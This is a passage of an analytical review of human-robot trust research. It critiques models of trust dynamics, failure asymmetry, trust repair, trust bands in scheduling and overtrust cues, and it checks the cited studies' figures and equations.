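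The comparison is somewhat uneven because the coupled model has 152 parameters fitted to the players' choices, while the difference needs no fitting. The researchers found little overfitting when they trained the model on half the players and tested it on the other half, so its better score is probably not an accident of the fit. The bigger problem is that players steered the penguin whether or not they used the assistant, so someone who trusted both herself and the assistant could use both. A supervisor has to choose between letting the robots work and taking over. The result is therefore evidence against subtraction as a general rule, but weaker evidence against it for supervisory control.

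The next table gives the probability, in per cent, that a player has high trust in the following round. "Better" means fewer collisions and a shorter time than in the previous round, and "worse" means more collisions and a longer time. The ranges are values of the assistant's scaling factor.

| Present state | Better, 0.7–0.9 | Better, 1.0–1.2 | Better, 1.3–1.5 | Worse, 0.7–0.9 | Worse, 1.0–1.2 | Worse, 1.3–1.5 |
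|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, low self-confidence | 100 | 2 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Low trust, high self-confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High trust, low self-confidence | 27 | 22 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| High trust, high self-confidence | 96 | 94 | 100 | 32 | 94 | 97 |

Self-confident players mostly keep the trust they had, but their trust falls when the assistant damps their input and they play worse. (The paper's discussion also describes confident players losing trust after worse play at the two higher settings, but its tables give the 94% and 97% shown here.) Trust changes far more among players with low self-confidence. When their trust is low and they play worse, their trust almost always rises. Williams, Yuh and Jain suggest that these players blame themselves for the bad round, not the assistant.

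The numbers may not support that explanation. At the two higher settings, an unconfident player who keeps getting worse would switch between low and high trust after almost every round, which few people seem likely to do. The researchers fitted the model without the trust ratings, then labelled the hidden states with more reliance as high trust. For confident players the choice was obvious, because reliance was 89% in one state and 10% in the other. For unconfident players it was 51% and 50%, which gives almost no basis for calling either state high trust. The upper half of the pattern may therefore be real for confident players but partly an artefact of labelling for unconfident ones.

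Players rated their self-confidence 7.5 points lower in rounds with one collision than in rounds without any, and 24.7 points lower in rounds with five. Their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly at any number of collisions. Self-confidence that was 10 points higher was associated with trust that was 3.4 points higher, after controlling for performance and whether the assistant was on. If people trusted a machine more because they felt worse at the task, higher self-confidence should be associated with lower trust. This result is not decisive, because some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce a positive relation by itself. But it does not support the idea that a tired supervisor's trust rises.

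### How workload changes the supervisor's performance

So far the supervisor's capability has gone up or down for no stated reason. One reason is how busy she is. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), use a formula that follows the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which people perform best at a moderate level of arousal:

$$P_H = (P_{\max}-P_{\min})\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\right)^{1-\beta} + P_{\min}$$

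Here $r$ is the operator's utilisation, from 0 to 1. It rises while she controls a robot by hand and falls while the robots work by themselves. Task difficulty is described by $\beta$, also between 0 and 1, with smaller values for harder tasks.

Performance peaks where $r = \beta$. To see why, take the logarithm of the part that depends on $r$, which is $\beta\ln r + (1-\beta)\ln(1-r)$ plus a constant, and set its slope to zero:

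$$\frac{\beta}{r} - \frac{1-\beta}{1-r} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \beta$$

Performance rises with workload up to that point and falls beyond it. At the peak, both fractions in the formula equal 1, so performance is $P_{\max}$. Performance on a harder task therefore peaks at a lower workload.

Wang and colleagues start their simulation with $r = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.8$ and performance on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula then gives

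$$P_H = \left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^{0.8}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^{0.2} \approx 0.19 \times 1.35 \approx 0.26$$

which is close to the initial performance of 0.25 that they set. An operator with very little to do on an easy task is thus at about a quarter of her best. At a utilisation of 0.5 she reaches 0.82, at 0.8 she reaches 1, and at 0.95 she is back down to 0.87. If the task were harder, with $\beta = 0.3$, a utilisation of 0.8 would leave her at 0.56.

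The formula is convenient, but it gives implausible values at its extremes. With the minimum set to zero, an operator who has done nothing recently has a performance of exactly zero, which implies she cannot steer at all. The formula also does not model fatigue directly, so two operators with the same utilisation perform equally well even if one has just started and the other has been working for ten hours. It does capture a real difficulty for supervision, though. Robots that need little attention leave the supervisor underused, so her performance can decline without her having a chance to notice.

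### Whether human performance belongs in an equation for trust

In Wang and colleagues' equation, the operator's trust in the robots depends only on the previous level of trust and on the robots' performance and fault rate. They also calculate human performance, but use it in a separate value for the robots' trust in the operator. They justify leaving it out of the operator's trust by citing a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They report that it found trust to be strongly related to robot performance, moderately related to the environment, and least related to human performance.

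The meta-analysis does not contradict Lee and Moray, because it concerns what people's trust depends on, while their equation concerns which controller people use. A supervisor's performance can affect that choice by changing her self-confidence without changing her trust, as it does in Gao and Lee's model.

The ranking is also less firm as evidence about trust than it sounds. In a meta-analysis that Chiou and colleagues describe, apparently the same one, Hancock and colleagues found that robot performance had the largest influence but asked for more experiments on human factors. An important factor can rank last if few people have studied it. Chiou and colleagues also report that a later meta-analysis by Schaefer and colleagues confirmed that factors related to human performance and factors related to the automation both matter.

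On balance, leaving human performance out of the trust equation is a reasonable simplification. In the penguin game, collisions were clearly related to self-confidence but not significantly related to trust, and the data from See's operators give some support for the same separation. The coupled model is the main reason for doubt, but its most striking results concern unconfident players, whose trust it identifies worst. Leaving human performance out of a prediction of reliance is much harder to defend, because it removes one side of the comparison the supervisor makes.

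The omission also matters when researchers infer trust from behaviour, as Xu and Dudek do with OPTIMo. If a supervisor notices she is tired and stops taking over from the drone, the model would raise its estimate of her trust, even though her opinion of the drone may not have changed.

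## How trust falls after failures and recovers after successes

Under the one-line rule, a failure lowers trust as much as an equally large success raises it. Many researchers instead expect an asymmetric response, in which poor performance changes trust by a different amount, or at a different speed, than equally good performance. If failures lower trust more than successes raise it, the search robots need several good steps to make up for one bad one, and even a robot with a decent record may struggle to earn its supervisor's trust.

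### A single bad run

People often stop trusting a robot after one failure. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) recruited 106 people online to find their way out of a simulated office building. Each person played two rounds in different mazes, and chose before each round whether to follow a guide robot. The good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. The slow robot had to search and took about 90 seconds, and the failed robot drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. Participants earned a $1 bonus if they got out within 30 seconds, and the bonus shrank after that, reaching zero at 90 seconds.

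In the first round, 90 people chose the robot, although they had never used it. They split evenly between the three kinds of robot. After a slow or failed run, reported trust fell by 53%, compared with 4% after a good run. In the second round, 24 of the 60 people with a bad robot said they trusted it, compared with 24 of the 30 with a good one.

These figures show how many people lost trust but not how much trust each person lost. Participants could only agree or disagree that they had trusted the robot, or answer that trust had played no part in their decision. A fall in trust from 55 to 45 on a 100-point scale could change an answer from "agree" to "disagree", and so could a fall from 90 to 10.

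Behaviour changed less than reported trust. Of the 60 people with a bad robot, 42 followed it again, compared with 25 of the 30 with a good one, but this difference was not significant. Some wrote that the robot still did better than they would have alone, some expected it to improve, and others were curious.

In a second experiment, with 129 people, the researchers replaced the bonus with a simulated emergency in which participants had 60 seconds to get out "alive". Reported trust again fell by 53% after a bad run, but this time half of the participants also stopped using the robot, compared with 3% after a good run. Higher stakes probably made people act on their distrust, but the emergency robot also looked different and its slow version could no longer get anyone out in time, which may also have contributed.

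Whether the robot was slow or never reached the exit made no significant difference in either experiment. People may respond to how many times a robot fails and not to how serious each failure is. But participants lost nearly the whole reward with either robot, so the experiments are a poor test of whether bigger failures reduce trust more.

People also have to notice a failure before it lowers their trust. In pilot tests, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except the exit. In the bonus experiment, six of the 60 people with a bad robot didn't notice that it had done badly, and all six said they trusted it.

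The robots performed at the same level in both rounds, so neither experiment could show how trust recovers. The failure was also the participants' first experience of the robot, so they had no earlier successes to weigh against it.

### Early and late failures

Early failures may do lasting damage to trust. *Trust Interplay*, by Manor, Parush and Erel, reports that Xu and Howard found in 2018 that robots that did well at the start kept people's trust in later interactions, while robots that made early errors suffered a persistent loss of trust. In 2012, Desai and colleagues studied the timing of failures with 24 participants by lowering a robot's reliability at different points in a run. Manor and colleagues take the result as evidence that consistent performance matters a great deal for trust, even when it is imperfect.

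If failures lower trust more than successes raise it, that could explain why consistency matters. Suppose a supervisor always expects three survivors per step, gains 4 points of trust for each one above that number, and loses 8 for each one below it. Her trust stays the same if the robots find three every step, but it falls by 8 points every two steps if they alternate between five and one, even though the average is the same.

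Early successes do not preserve trust in a robot for long, though. Manor and colleagues had 30 students solve 12 visual puzzles beside a robot that looked like a desk lamp. For one group, the robot got the first three puzzles right and then all but one of the others wrong. Only one of the ten students in this group said they would trust its answer to a difficult problem, compared with seven of the ten whose robot was always right and two of the ten whose robot gave no answers. The first puzzles were the easiest, so the students may have given the robot little credit for solving them.

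### Counting successes and failures

Researchers can track trust more closely by asking about it after every trial, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) did in *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics*. The work of Yang's group points to three patterns. Trust is continuous, so its current level depends on its level a moment earlier. Failures lower trust more than successes raise it. Trust also becomes more stable with experience, so the hundredth result changes it less than the first.

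The model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2021) includes all three. It predicts trust as $T = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, using the same running counts of successes and failures as the beta-distribution alternative to OPTIMo. Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a separate weight $w_f$ to $\beta$, so failures can count for more than successes.

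The supervisor's initial counts, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, represent what she thinks of the robots before she has seen them work. In an invented example, both are 5, a success counts as 2 and a failure counts as 4. The robots succeed in two steps, fail in the next, then succeed in three more.

| Event | α | β | Trust | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 50.0% | – |
| Success | 7 | 5 | 58.3% | +8.3 |
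| Success | 9 | 5 | 64.3% | +6.0 |
| Failure | 9 | 9 | 50.0% | −14.3 |
| Success | 11 | 9 | 55.0% | +5.0 |
| Success | 13 | 9 | 59.1% | +4.1 |
| Success | 15 | 9 | 62.5% | +3.4 |

One failure erases the gains from two successes, and three more successes do not quite return trust to its level before the failure. A fourth would raise trust to 65.4%, just above that level.

To see why later events count for less, write $N$ for the sum of the two counts before an event. Subtracting the old value of trust from the new one gives

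$$\text{success: } \Delta T = \frac{w_s\,(1-T)}{N+w_s} \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \Delta T = -\frac{w_f\,T}{N+w_f}$$

Each event increases $N$, which makes the next change smaller. Large initial counts also make changes smaller. A supervisor who starts with 50 and 50 has the same trust as one who starts with 5 and 5, but an immediate failure would lower her trust by 1.9 points instead of 14.3.

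The equations contain a second source of asymmetry. A success raises trust by a fraction of its distance from 100%, while a failure lowers it by a fraction of its current level. When a supervisor's trust is high, a failure therefore lowers it more than a success raises it, even if successes and failures have the same weight.

Over a long period, the initial counts stop mattering. If the robots succeed in a share $r$ of their steps, trust approaches

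$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

With the weights in the example, a supervisor's trust ends up at 82% for robots that succeed 90% of the time and at 54% for robots that succeed 70% of the time. More experience does not close the gaps between trust and success rate. If 90% is the right level of trust for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, a supervisor with these weights will always undertrust it.

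Some of the model's other consequences are less plausible. Predicted trust depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, so the six steps in the table would end at 62.5% in any order. An early failure lowers trust along the way but leaves final trust no lower than a late failure would, which fits badly with the persistent loss that Xu and Howard observed. Unlike Mangalindan and Srivastava's model, this one also never discounts old events. After 1,000 successes followed by 100 failures in a row, the supervisor's trust would still be 83%, although any sensible person would have stepped in long before.

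### Testing the model

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Its typical error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, applied the model to a task in which it is less obvious what counts as a success. Each of the 45 participants played a soldier searching 100 houses with the help of a drone. At each house, the drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot vehicle first. Sending the vehicle took about 10 seconds, while walking into a threat without it lost the soldier 5 points of health. The researchers counted a recommendation as a success if following it earned more than doing the opposite would have. Participants reported their trust on a slider after each house.

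The researchers fitted the two weights and the two initial counts to each person's first 20 reports, then updated them after every five houses. The typical error was 0.127, nearly twice Guo and Yang's. One reason may be that Bhat and colleagues counted the drone's recommendation to use the vehicle as a failure if the house turned out to be empty, although a participant may have thought the caution was sensible.

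An error of 0.127 is hard to judge by itself, and Bhat and colleagues do not compare it with the error of a rule that repeats each person's last report. That rule might also predict trust quite well, because people's trust may change little from one house to the next.

### Three types of people

The model fits some people much better than others. Guo and Yang divided their participants into three types, and Bhat and colleagues found the same three. *Bayesian decision makers* generally have high trust, and it changes roughly as the model predicts. They are named after Bayesian inference, a method of revising beliefs as evidence comes in. *Oscillators* change their trust quickly and by large amounts, which makes them hard to predict. *Disbelievers* are predictable, but their trust stays low.

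Bhat and colleagues clustered people using only two numbers per person, the model's prediction error and the average logarithm of their trust. An oscillator is therefore, almost by definition, someone whose trust the model predicts poorly. This may be because the person overreacts to each result, or because they react sensibly to something that the success count leaves out.

Bhat and colleagues also compared the three types on eight traits that might predict a person's type. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than both other types and were less extroverted than oscillators, but only the difference in expectations remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It is also the most plausible result, since someone who expects little of machines could well start with a large $\beta_0$ and need many successes to overcome it.

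Oscillators reported more frustration after the task than Bayesian decision makers. Their frustration may have caused the swings in their trust, or the experiences behind those swings may have frustrated them.

### How much more failures weigh

A larger fall in trust after a failure does not by itself show that people give failures more weight. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with numbers from 30 university students, who worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task it first succeeded and then failed by design, and the students filled in the Trust Perception Scale after each event.

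In the delivery task, average trust rose 11.2 points after the success, from 65.3 to 76.5, then fell 19.5 points after the failure, to 57.0. Nearly all of this difference comes from the level of trust before each event, since trust could rise by at most 34.7 points after the success but could fall by up to 76.5 after the failure. Fitting the Beta model to the three averages gives a failure weight only 6% larger than the success weight.

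In the counting task, trust rose from 65.2 to 74.2 and then fell to 54.1. The same calculation gives failures a weight 44% larger than that of successes. Failures therefore seem to affect trust more than successes do, but the difference is smaller than the raw falls suggest. These averages can hide large differences between people. The robot also displayed a happy face and spoke a short confirmation after each success, which may have added to the gain in trust.

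Trust fell by 20.1 points after the second failure, slightly more than after the first. If trust becomes more stable with experience, the second drop should have been smaller. Perhaps people judged the robot afresh because the task was new. The comparison is uncertain, however, because Naderi and colleagues write that they randomised the order of the tasks but present delivery as the first one throughout.

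### Whether people judge robots more harshly than humans

People punished a human teammate's mistake more severely than a robot's in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology by Ching Guo (2026), who is not the Guo who co-authored the Beta model. Some psychologists think the reverse should happen, because people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Forty people built figures from blocks, half following spoken instructions from a human teammate and half from a humanoid robot called Navel. The first round went well. In the second, the human or robot left out a block and then admitted the mistake. Before the third, it or they apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, and then gave correct instructions.

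The next table shows the average scores after each round. The overall score combines the three scores below it. "Goodwill" is the belief that the teammate cares about the participant's interests.

| Score | Human, round 1 | Human, round 2 (mistake) | Human, round 3 (repair) | Robot, round 1 | Robot, round 2 (mistake) | Robot, round 3 (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
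| Goodwill | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Willingness to rely | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

The human's mistake lowered overall trust by 1.31 points, and the robot's lowered it by 0.33. Guo suggests that people expected more of the human and therefore had more trust to lose. In the Beta model, too, trust falls after a failure in proportion to its current level. But trust in the human fell four times as much as trust in the robot. If the questionnaire uses the usual scale from 1 to 7, the higher starting point should make the fall only about a third larger.

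The separate scores explain most of the gap. Competence ratings fell by about the same amount for the human (2.01 points) and the robot (1.80). But the robot's goodwill score rose by 1.18 points after its mistake, which offset much of the loss. Participants had initially doubted that the robot cared about them, and its admission of fault may have pleasantly surprised them. Willingness to rely fell further for the human but ended at almost exactly the same level for both.

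The thesis therefore gives little reason to think that people judged the human's error itself more harshly than the robot's. It is some evidence against the idea that people judge robots more harshly than humans, at least for a talking robot with a face that admits its mistakes. The evidence is only suggestive, because each group had 20 people, all aged 18 to 27, whom Guo recruited through personal contacts. Guo's sister and friends played the human teammate, and Guo assigned people to groups partly by availability. The participants also took instructions from the robot instead of supervising it, and a supervisor watching search robots on a screen has no obvious reason to rate their goodwill.

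### Apologies and renewed success

Trust repair is the attempt to restore trust after a failure, for example with an apology, an explanation or better work. In the experiment by Naderi and colleagues, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance after each failure. Average trust then rose from 57.0 to 65.6 in the delivery task and from 54.1 to 61.8 in the counting task, which recovered 44% and 38% of the lost trust. After a short pause for reflection, average trust had fallen by less than a point in each task.

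Every group received the apology, so nobody knows how much of this recovery the apology caused. Some annoyance may fade by itself, and participants who have just watched a robot apologise can easily guess what the next questionnaire is meant to detect.

The apology improved people's opinion of the robot's manner more than their opinion of its work. In the delivery task, the average score for being friendly, supportive and communicative fell to the mid-60s after the failure and returned to the high 70s after the apology. The score for being reliable, predictable and able to meet the needs of the task fell from the 70s to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. This is sensible, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will find the right brick next time. But the overall trust score averages the two, so a robot can raise it by being pleasant. If the apology leads a supervisor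 to rely on the robot more, it has made her calibration worse.

Some participants were less receptive to the apology. Among the five with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology in the delivery task, and several said they would prefer immediate action on a noisy building site under time pressure. The five with the most positive attitudes didn't respond to the apology. In the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, it raised trust, but the gain soon faded. These groups are far too small to support Naderi and colleagues' advice to adapt a robot's apologies to the user's age and attitudes.

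Guo's participants gave their last ratings after the teammate had apologised and completed a correct round. By then the robot's competence rating had regained 1.42 of the 1.80 points it had lost (79%), and the human teammate's had regained 82%. In the experiment by Naderi and colleagues, where the robot had only apologised, its competence rating regained closer to half of what it had lost. The two experiments used different questionnaires and tasks, but we would expect this difference if people need to see a robot succeed before they believe in its ability again.

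Overall trust in Guo's robot ended at 5.24, above its starting level of 4.75, mainly because its goodwill score kept rising. Willingness to rely on the robot barely exceeded its starting level and remained well below willingness to rely on the human.

Naderi and colleagues also found that trust scores can recover better than reliance. After each task, they asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar one. 90% said yes after one failure, but only 63% did after two. Yet average trust after the second apology was 61.0, about 4 points below its level before participants worked with the robot.

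## Keeping trust between an upper and a lower limit

A supervisor can trust robots too much or too little, so a designer should not simply try to raise her trust. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust whatever the technology. One alternative is to aim for a desired trust band, where the designer wants trust to stay between a lower and an upper limit.

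Researchers also call such a band a trust region, which can be confusing. The band is a goal, whereas a response region is a part of the trust and performance space where one update rule applies. In numerical optimisation, a trust region is the range within which an approximate formula is accurate enough to use. Wang and colleagues made a detailed attempt to keep trust inside a band in their 2015 scheduling paper, but they cite only a 1998 optimisation paper for the idea, so their limits have no basis in evidence about people.

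### Two trust equations and a rule

Wang and colleagues give the operator's trust in a robot as

$$T_{HR}(k) = A_1T_{HR}(k-1) + B_1P_R(k) - B_2P_R(k-1) + D_1F_R(k) - D_2F_R(k-1)$$

where $P_R$ is the robot's performance, $F_R$ is its fault rate, and the other letters are constants that depend on the operator, the robot and the task. If $A_1 = 1$, $B_1 = B_2$ and $D_1 = D_2$, trust moves only when performance or the fault rate changes.

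A mirror equation gives the robot's trust in the operator:

$$T_{RH}(k) = A_2T_{RH}(k-1) + C_1P_H(k) - C_2P_H(k-1) + E_1F_H(k) - E_2F_H(k-1)$$

Here $P_H$ is human performance, which comes from the workload formula described earlier, and $F_H$ is the human's fault rate. The robot's "trust" is only a number the software calculates to represent how much the robot should rely on the operator's commands.

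Each kind of trust has its own limits, and crossing one calls for a change of control:

| | Above the upper limit | Below the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's trust in the robot | Operator takes manual control | Operator lets the robot work |
| Robot's trust in the operator | Operator lets the robot work | Operator takes manual control |

In the top row, the operator must do the opposite of what her trust inclines her to do. The software therefore has to tell her what to do, and the model assumes she obeys.

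The two rows can also conflict. If both kinds of trust are too high, one rule calls for manual control and the other for autonomous work, so the scheduling algorithm adds one second to the time the operator should spend on the robot and then immediately subtracts it.

### One operator and three robots

Wang and colleagues simulated an operator who had three robots but could control only one at a time. In every ten-second period, the robots were initially due two, three and four seconds of manual control, a total of nine seconds.

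Among the robots that are still due some time, the operator attends to the one with the smallest gap. The algorithm calculates two gaps for each robot: how far the operator's trust is below its upper limit, and how far the robot's trust is above its lower limit. Both measure how close the robot is to needing manual control. At the start, the gaps for the operator's trust were the smaller ones:

| Robot | Desired band | Operator's initial trust | Gap to upper limit | Initial manual time per 10 s |
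|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45–2.15 | 1.93 | 0.22 | 2 s |
| 2 | 1.35–2.35 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 3 s |
| 3 | 1.25–2.25 | 1.98 | 0.27 | 4 s |

Robot 1 gets the operator's attention first, even though she trusts robot 3 more and the method is called "highest-trust-first". The trust values have no unit and are not linked to a questionnaire, so it is unclear what a trust of 1.93 would mean for a real operator.

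The algorithm also adjusts the manual time based on the last ten seconds. If the operator's trust came close to the upper limit without dropping to the middle of the band, the robot gets one more second. If trust came close to the lower limit without rising to the middle, the robot gets one second less. The robot's trust in the operator changes the time in the opposite direction.

These adjustments can require more time than the operator has. If all three robots needed one more second than at the start, she would have to provide 12 seconds of control every ten seconds. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether a team is "schedulable", which they define to mean that every trust value stays inside its band. Checking every value at every step is slow, so they derive conditions that can be checked at a few points. Wang (2015) reports in a master's thesis, *Co-Design of Dynamic Real-Time Scheduling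 and Cooperative Control for Human-Agent Collaboration Systems*, that this made the test about six times faster.

But the conditions require only that each robot get its allotted time before its next period begins. They don't include trust values, so a robot can meet them even if trust has moved outside the limits.

The only remaining evidence that the schedule controls trust is the Matlab simulation, which involved no human subjects. Both kinds of trust stayed inside the bands for all three robots over 200 time steps. The abstract of the journal version, *Dynamic real-time scheduling for human-agent collaboration systems based on mutual trust* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2015), also reports only simulation results.

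### The signs of the performance coefficients

The coefficients printed in the paper cannot have produced this result. They are $A_1 = 1$, $B_1 = -0.5$ and $B_2 = 0.5$, so the equation becomes

$$T_{HR}(k) = T_{HR}(k-1) - 0.5\,P_R(k) - 0.5\,P_R(k-1) + \text{fault term}$$

Performance is always positive in the simulation, so apart from the tiny fault term, trust falls at every step. Robot 1's performance never drops below 0.02, so trust in it falls by at least 0.02 per step. Starting from 1.93, trust would fall below the lower limit of 1.45 within about 24 steps.

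The thesis prints the same values for this simulation. The likeliest explanation is that $B_2$ should be −0.5 as well. Trust would then respond to the change in performance:

$$T_{HR}(k) = T_{HR}(k-1) - 0.5\,[P_R(k) - P_R(k-1)] + \text{fault term}$$

This version can keep trust between the limits, but the operator's trust now falls when the robot improves and rises when it gets worse. The experiments on failure and recovery found the opposite.

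The minus sign may still be deliberate, because the control rule depends on it. Robots in the simulation always deteriorate when they work alone and improve under manual control. Two seconds of manual control raise robot 1's performance from 0.08 to 0.42, which lowers trust from 1.93 to 1.76. After eight seconds alone, its performance falls to 0.11 and trust rises to 1.92. With a plus sign, taking over from an overtrusted robot would make the operator trust it even more.

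Wang uses a plus sign in the trust equation in a later chapter of the thesis, where two operators supervise four swarms of robots. With $B_1 = B_2 = 0.5$, better performance raises trust. The rule is reversed to match, so an operator steps in when trust in a swarm approaches the lower limit, because the swarm is losing its formation and needs help. This is a more sensible model of supervision, but it contradicts the rule in the 2015 paper.

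The fault term has a similar problem. Its coefficients are positive, so a rising fault rate slightly increases trust. The simulated fault rates also come from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of them are negative, which is impossible for a real fault rate. Neither problem affects the result much, because the coefficients are only 0.005.

There is a more serious problem with the corrected equation. The changes add up to the present performance minus the initial performance, so for robot 1, ignoring faults,

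$$T_{HR}(k) = 1.93 - 0.5\,[P_R(k) - 0.08]$$

Robot 1's performance always lies between 0.02 and 0.85, so trust in it always lies between about 1.55 and 1.96. That is inside the band of 1.45 to 2.15, whatever the operator does. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two robots, and for all three robots' trust in the operator. If this is the equation that Wang and colleagues simulated, any schedule would have kept trust within the limits, so their result is not evidence that their schedule works.

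### Miscalibrated trust inside the band

Even if the signs were corrected and the simulation rerun, trust inside the band could still be miscalibrated, because a fixed band does not depend on what the robot can do.

Suppose the search supervisor's trust is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the designer wants to keep it between 40 and 70. Her trust is well calibrated when it equals the percentage of survivors the robots find. At first the robots find 60% and her trust is 60. Then fog reduces their success to 25%, but she barely notices, and her trust falls only to 55. She now overtrusts the robots by 30 points, but the software detects no problem because her trust is still within the limits.

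Keeping trust within the band can also make a good situation worse. If new sensors let the robots find 90% of the survivors and the supervisor's trust rises to 88, her trust is almost perfectly calibrated. But 88 is above the upper limit, so under the rule she would have to take over from robots that are performing well. If the robots found only 10% of the survivors and her trust fell to match, she would have to leave them alone.

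A band makes more sense if the robots' ability hardly varies, because the designer could set the limits around a level of trust that suits that ability, and the software would not have to keep estimating it. But for automated driving, Walker and colleagues argue that trust should match the system's reliability in the current situation, and that a driver's trust can be well calibrated in some situations and badly calibrated in others. One pair of limits for a whole journey cannot account for these changes in reliability.

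Williams and colleagues may run into the same difficulty. They plan to have the robots estimate the supervisor's trust and adjust their own settings to guide that trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium", but a level of trust that is appropriate in clear weather may be far too high in fog.

A designer can instead put the limits on the gap between trust and ability. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for calibrating trust in AI systems, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust:

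$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

Trust counts as well calibrated while $\Delta_t$ stays between $-\tau$ and $+\tau$. A gap outside this range is overtrust if positive and undertrust if negative, and either triggers a warning. The designer chooses $\tau$, and a smaller value suits riskier work. With a $\tau$ of 10, the acceptable range in the fog example would move from 50–70 to 15–35, and a trust of 55 would trigger a warning.

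This is in effect a band that moves with the robot. It corrects the logical fault in a fixed band, but it needs two estimates on the same scale. If the robots overestimate their own performance in fog, when the supervisor most needs a warning, $M_t$ stays high and she gets none.

### Judging trust from reliance and ability

Okamura and Yamada avoid estimating trust as a number in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. They look at whether a person relies on a machine and ask whether she or the machine is really better at the task. Their criterion uses four probabilities:

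- $P_{auto}$, the probability that the machine does the task correctly
- $P_{trust}$, the person's estimate of $P_{auto}$
- $P_{man}$, the probability that the person does it correctly by hand
- $\hat{P}_{man}$, her own estimate of $P_{man}$, which is her self-confidence

The two kinds of miscalibration are then

$$\text{overtrust: } P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \text{ and } P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

$$\text{undertrust: } P_{trust} < \hat{P}_{man} \text{ and } P_{man} < P_{auto}$$

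The researchers infer trust from behaviour. They assume that a supervisor who leaves the task to the robots trusts them more than herself, and that one who does it by hand trusts herself more. Judging whether her trust is too high or too low also requires an outside estimate of who would do the task better. A supervisor who leaves the search to the robots is overtrusting them if she would do better herself, whatever she might write on a questionnaire.

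The criterion detects mistakes that affect the work, but it doesn't always identify the mistaken belief. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor knows it. She succeeds 75% of the time but believes she succeeds 95% of the time, so she does the job by hand. This counts as undertrust under the criterion, although her trust in the robot is accurate and her self-confidence is too high. Another supervisor correctly believes she succeeds 75% of the time, but thinks a robot that succeeds 50% of the time succeeds 70% of the time. She also works by hand, so the criterion doesn't detect that she overestimates the robot by 20 points.

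*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas, though researchers measure them in largely the same way. The difference may not matter much to a designer who mainly wants the right party to do the job. It matters more when deciding how to correct poor reliance, because better information about the robot will not help a supervisor who overrates her own ability.

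### The pothole experiment

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to use the drone's automatic inspection or inspect the photograph themselves. The researchers told them that people get about 75% of manual inspections right.

For the first six checkpoints the weather was good, and the automatic inspection was 90% reliable. Then a thunderstorm began, and the inspection's reliability dropped to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the reliability throughout, so participants did not have to discover the drop for themselves.

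The software counted each choice of automatic inspection during the storm as a sign of overtrust. A participant who had also made that choice at at least one of the previous two checkpoints got a cue. Four groups each got a different cue, which was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a message that the choice might not be a good idea, or a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes. A fifth group got no cue. The analysis includes only the 116 of 194 participants who got through at least 15 checkpoints in time. The other 78 flew the drone too far off course.

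The next table compares the first six checkpoints with checkpoints 10 to 15, when the cues could appear.

| Cue | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

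Without a cue, most people kept using the automatic inspection even though it was right only half the time in the storm, and despite the thunder and the indicator. Showing people the machine's reliability was evidently not enough to make them switch, at least over a few minutes. All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection significantly more often during the storm than before it. But during the storm, only the group with the written message chose manual inspection significantly more often than the group without a cue.

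People who saw the written message were also significantly better at distinguishing damaged road from sound road. Their sensitivity score was 0.92, compared with 0.38 for people without a cue, where zero means guessing. The percentage of correct inspections did not differ significantly between the groups. The message group got 72% right, which was about half of the possible improvement, given that manual inspections during the storm were about 86% correct.

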